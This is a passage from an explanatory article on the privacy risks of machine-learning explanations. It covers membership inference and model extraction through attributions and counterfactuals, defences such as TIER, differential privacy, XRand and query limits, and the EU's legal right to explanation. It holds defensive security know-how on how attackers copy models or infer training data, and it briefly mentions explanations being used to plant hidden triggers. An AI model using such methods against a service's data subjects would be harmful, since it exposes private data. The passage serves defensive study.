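$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the pixels disappear, and $L_{\text{var}}$ measures how much the drop in confidence varies from picture to picture. The constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalties. Training also flips, rotates and crops the pictures at random.

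The table gives results for the seven explanation methods that Liu and colleagues used. Attack accuracy is balanced, so guessing scores 50%. OpenForensics is a collection of real and forged faces.

| Data | Test accuracy without TIER | Test accuracy with TIER | Attack accuracy without TIER | Attack accuracy with TIER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 42% | 79–87% | 58–60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 77% | 62–66% | 53–56% |
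| CINIC-10 | 63% | 62% | 71–74% | 53–56% |
| Traffic signs | 75% | 74% | 78–84% | 52–54% |
| OpenForensics | 70% | 67% | 68–70% | 53–55% |

On the traffic-sign dataset, the share of training-set members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell from 12–37% to at most 0.15%. On the other datasets it was already below 2%, so there was little to reduce.

TIER changes the membership signal without removing it. Masking 10% of the pixels changed an undefended CIFAR-100 model's predictions by an average of 2.6 for members and 2.2 for non-members. With TIER, the averages were 0.12 and 0.18. Predictions now change less for members than for non-members, and an attacker who expected this could use the reversed difference. Sharma and colleagues also audited their models with a classifier trained on the defended model's own members and non-members. At the chosen setting, the classifier still reached an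 AUC of 0.69 on CIFAR-100, down from 0.90, and between 0.52 and 0.58 on the other three datasets in the audit.

The explanations also got worse. A faithfulness score, which measures whether pixels with high attributions affect the output, was already low, between 0 and 0.11, and fell to around zero. The researchers regard this as a deliberate trade-off, and argue that the maps still look right because their cosine similarity to the original maps usually exceeds 0.8. But two maps filled with unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. On a stricter measure of visual structure, where 1 means identical, the SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps scored only 0.13 to 0.23.

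TIER's advantage over differential privacy is also uncertain. The private CIFAR-100 model in the comparison was only 14% accurate, even with $\varepsilon = 100$, which guarantees almost no privacy. *DeepLeak* reports an accuracy loss of 8% on the same dataset with $\varepsilon = 10$. The CIFAR-100 models in the TIER study were trained on only 10,000 images, and private training usually needs more data than that.

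### Protecting the explainer's data

LIME and SHAP often use background data that may be just as private as the training data. Suppose the toy lender's SHAP scores reveal that the average income of 20 background customers is 3.0. One customer leaves, and the scores then reveal an average of 2.8 for the other 19, so the missing customer's income was $20 \times 3.0 - 19 \times 2.8 = 6.8$. Making the model private wouldn't prevent this, because the leak comes from the explainer's data.

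Patel, Shokri and Zick make the explanation itself differentially private with respect to the background data used to compute it. Each new explanation uses that data again, so the privacy losses add up. Under the simplest accounting rule, a thousand explanations with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ each have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 10. According to *DeepLeak*, their algorithm therefore adapts its noisy calculations to use as little as possible of the *privacy budget*, the limit on the combined $\varepsilon$. The guarantee covers the people in the background data, but not the person requesting the explanation.

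Differential privacy can also be built into a counterfactual generator. Ezzeddine and colleagues did this in earlier work that Oksuz and colleagues review, and trained surrogates on the generator's output. The surrogates' agreement with the target fell towards the level reached without counterfactuals, while the counterfactuals remained somewhat useful as advice. The formal guarantee covers the data, so the protection of the model is a side effect of less precise counterfactuals.

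XRand randomises feature importances before releasing them. This follows the style of local differential privacy, which adds randomness to each reply instead of to the training. Its designers tested it against attackers who use explanations to plant a hidden trigger in a model. Oksuz and colleagues found no tests of XRand against extraction, membership inference or input reconstruction, so how well it protects against those attacks is unknown.

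### Limiting who can ask, and how often

Query limits work best when each reply contains little information. Suppose a service allows 100 queries per account. Copying Milli and colleagues' small digit network would take ten accounts if the service returned only predictions, but just 10 queries from one account if it returned gradients. An attacker can copy a linear classifier from a single exact counterfactual, which no usable query limit can prevent.

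Monitoring systems such as PRADA look for unusual patterns of queries, but an attack that needs only a few queries can look like normal use. An attacker can also spread queries over many accounts (a Sybil attack). Identity checks make that harder, but they don't stop real customers from pooling the replies they receive.

These defences don't protect explanations that have already left the service. Because a saved report can be stolen, it needs the same precautions as other personal data, such as encryption, a short retention period and a log of who opened it. Services can also vary the amount of detail by person. Allana and colleagues recommend access based on role, which would let a developer see the full array of attributions and a customer see a short list of reasons.

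Switching explanations off removes the easiest source of information about a model, but an outsider can still estimate gradients from raw scores, run LIME, or train a surrogate and explain that instead. To prevent this, the service would also have to restrict its predictions, and even labels alone can reveal the weights of small networks.

### What the law requires

Some services can't refuse to explain their decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman in Austria who couldn't get a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives her a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

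An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the credit company to disclose much more, including the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each of the woman's characteristics, the ranges of data that receive the same value, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule. For a model like the toy lender's, that would amount to handing over the model. The CJEU, however, found that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy the law, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

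Companies can protect trade secrets, but they can't decide alone what counts as one. Under the GDPR's preamble, trade secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information. If a company objects, an authority or court can examine the disputed material in closed proceedings, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) adds a second right, which lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions that significantly affect a person and rely on a high-risk system listed in the Act, with some exceptions. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk.

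Article 86 has probably applied since August 2, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amendment published that July postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. But the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that obligations the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates. A company might still argue that the right in Article 86 has no effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

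A lender could probably satisfy both the judgment and Article 86 with a short, plain-language account of the data it used and the main reasons for its decision. Neither requires a numerical attribution for every feature. The lender owes the explanation to the person the decision affects, so it doesn't have to offer an interface that explains unlimited invented inputs to anyone who asks.

The CJEU suggested that, for a credit profile, it may be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual and can leak information about the model. The lender with the small ReLU network could tell the applicant with income 2 and debt 1.3 that about 1,000 dollars less debt would have led to approval, which comes close to revealing a point on the decision boundary. The lender could instead say that 3,000 dollars less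 would have been enough, which is also true and still useful but locates the boundary less precisely.
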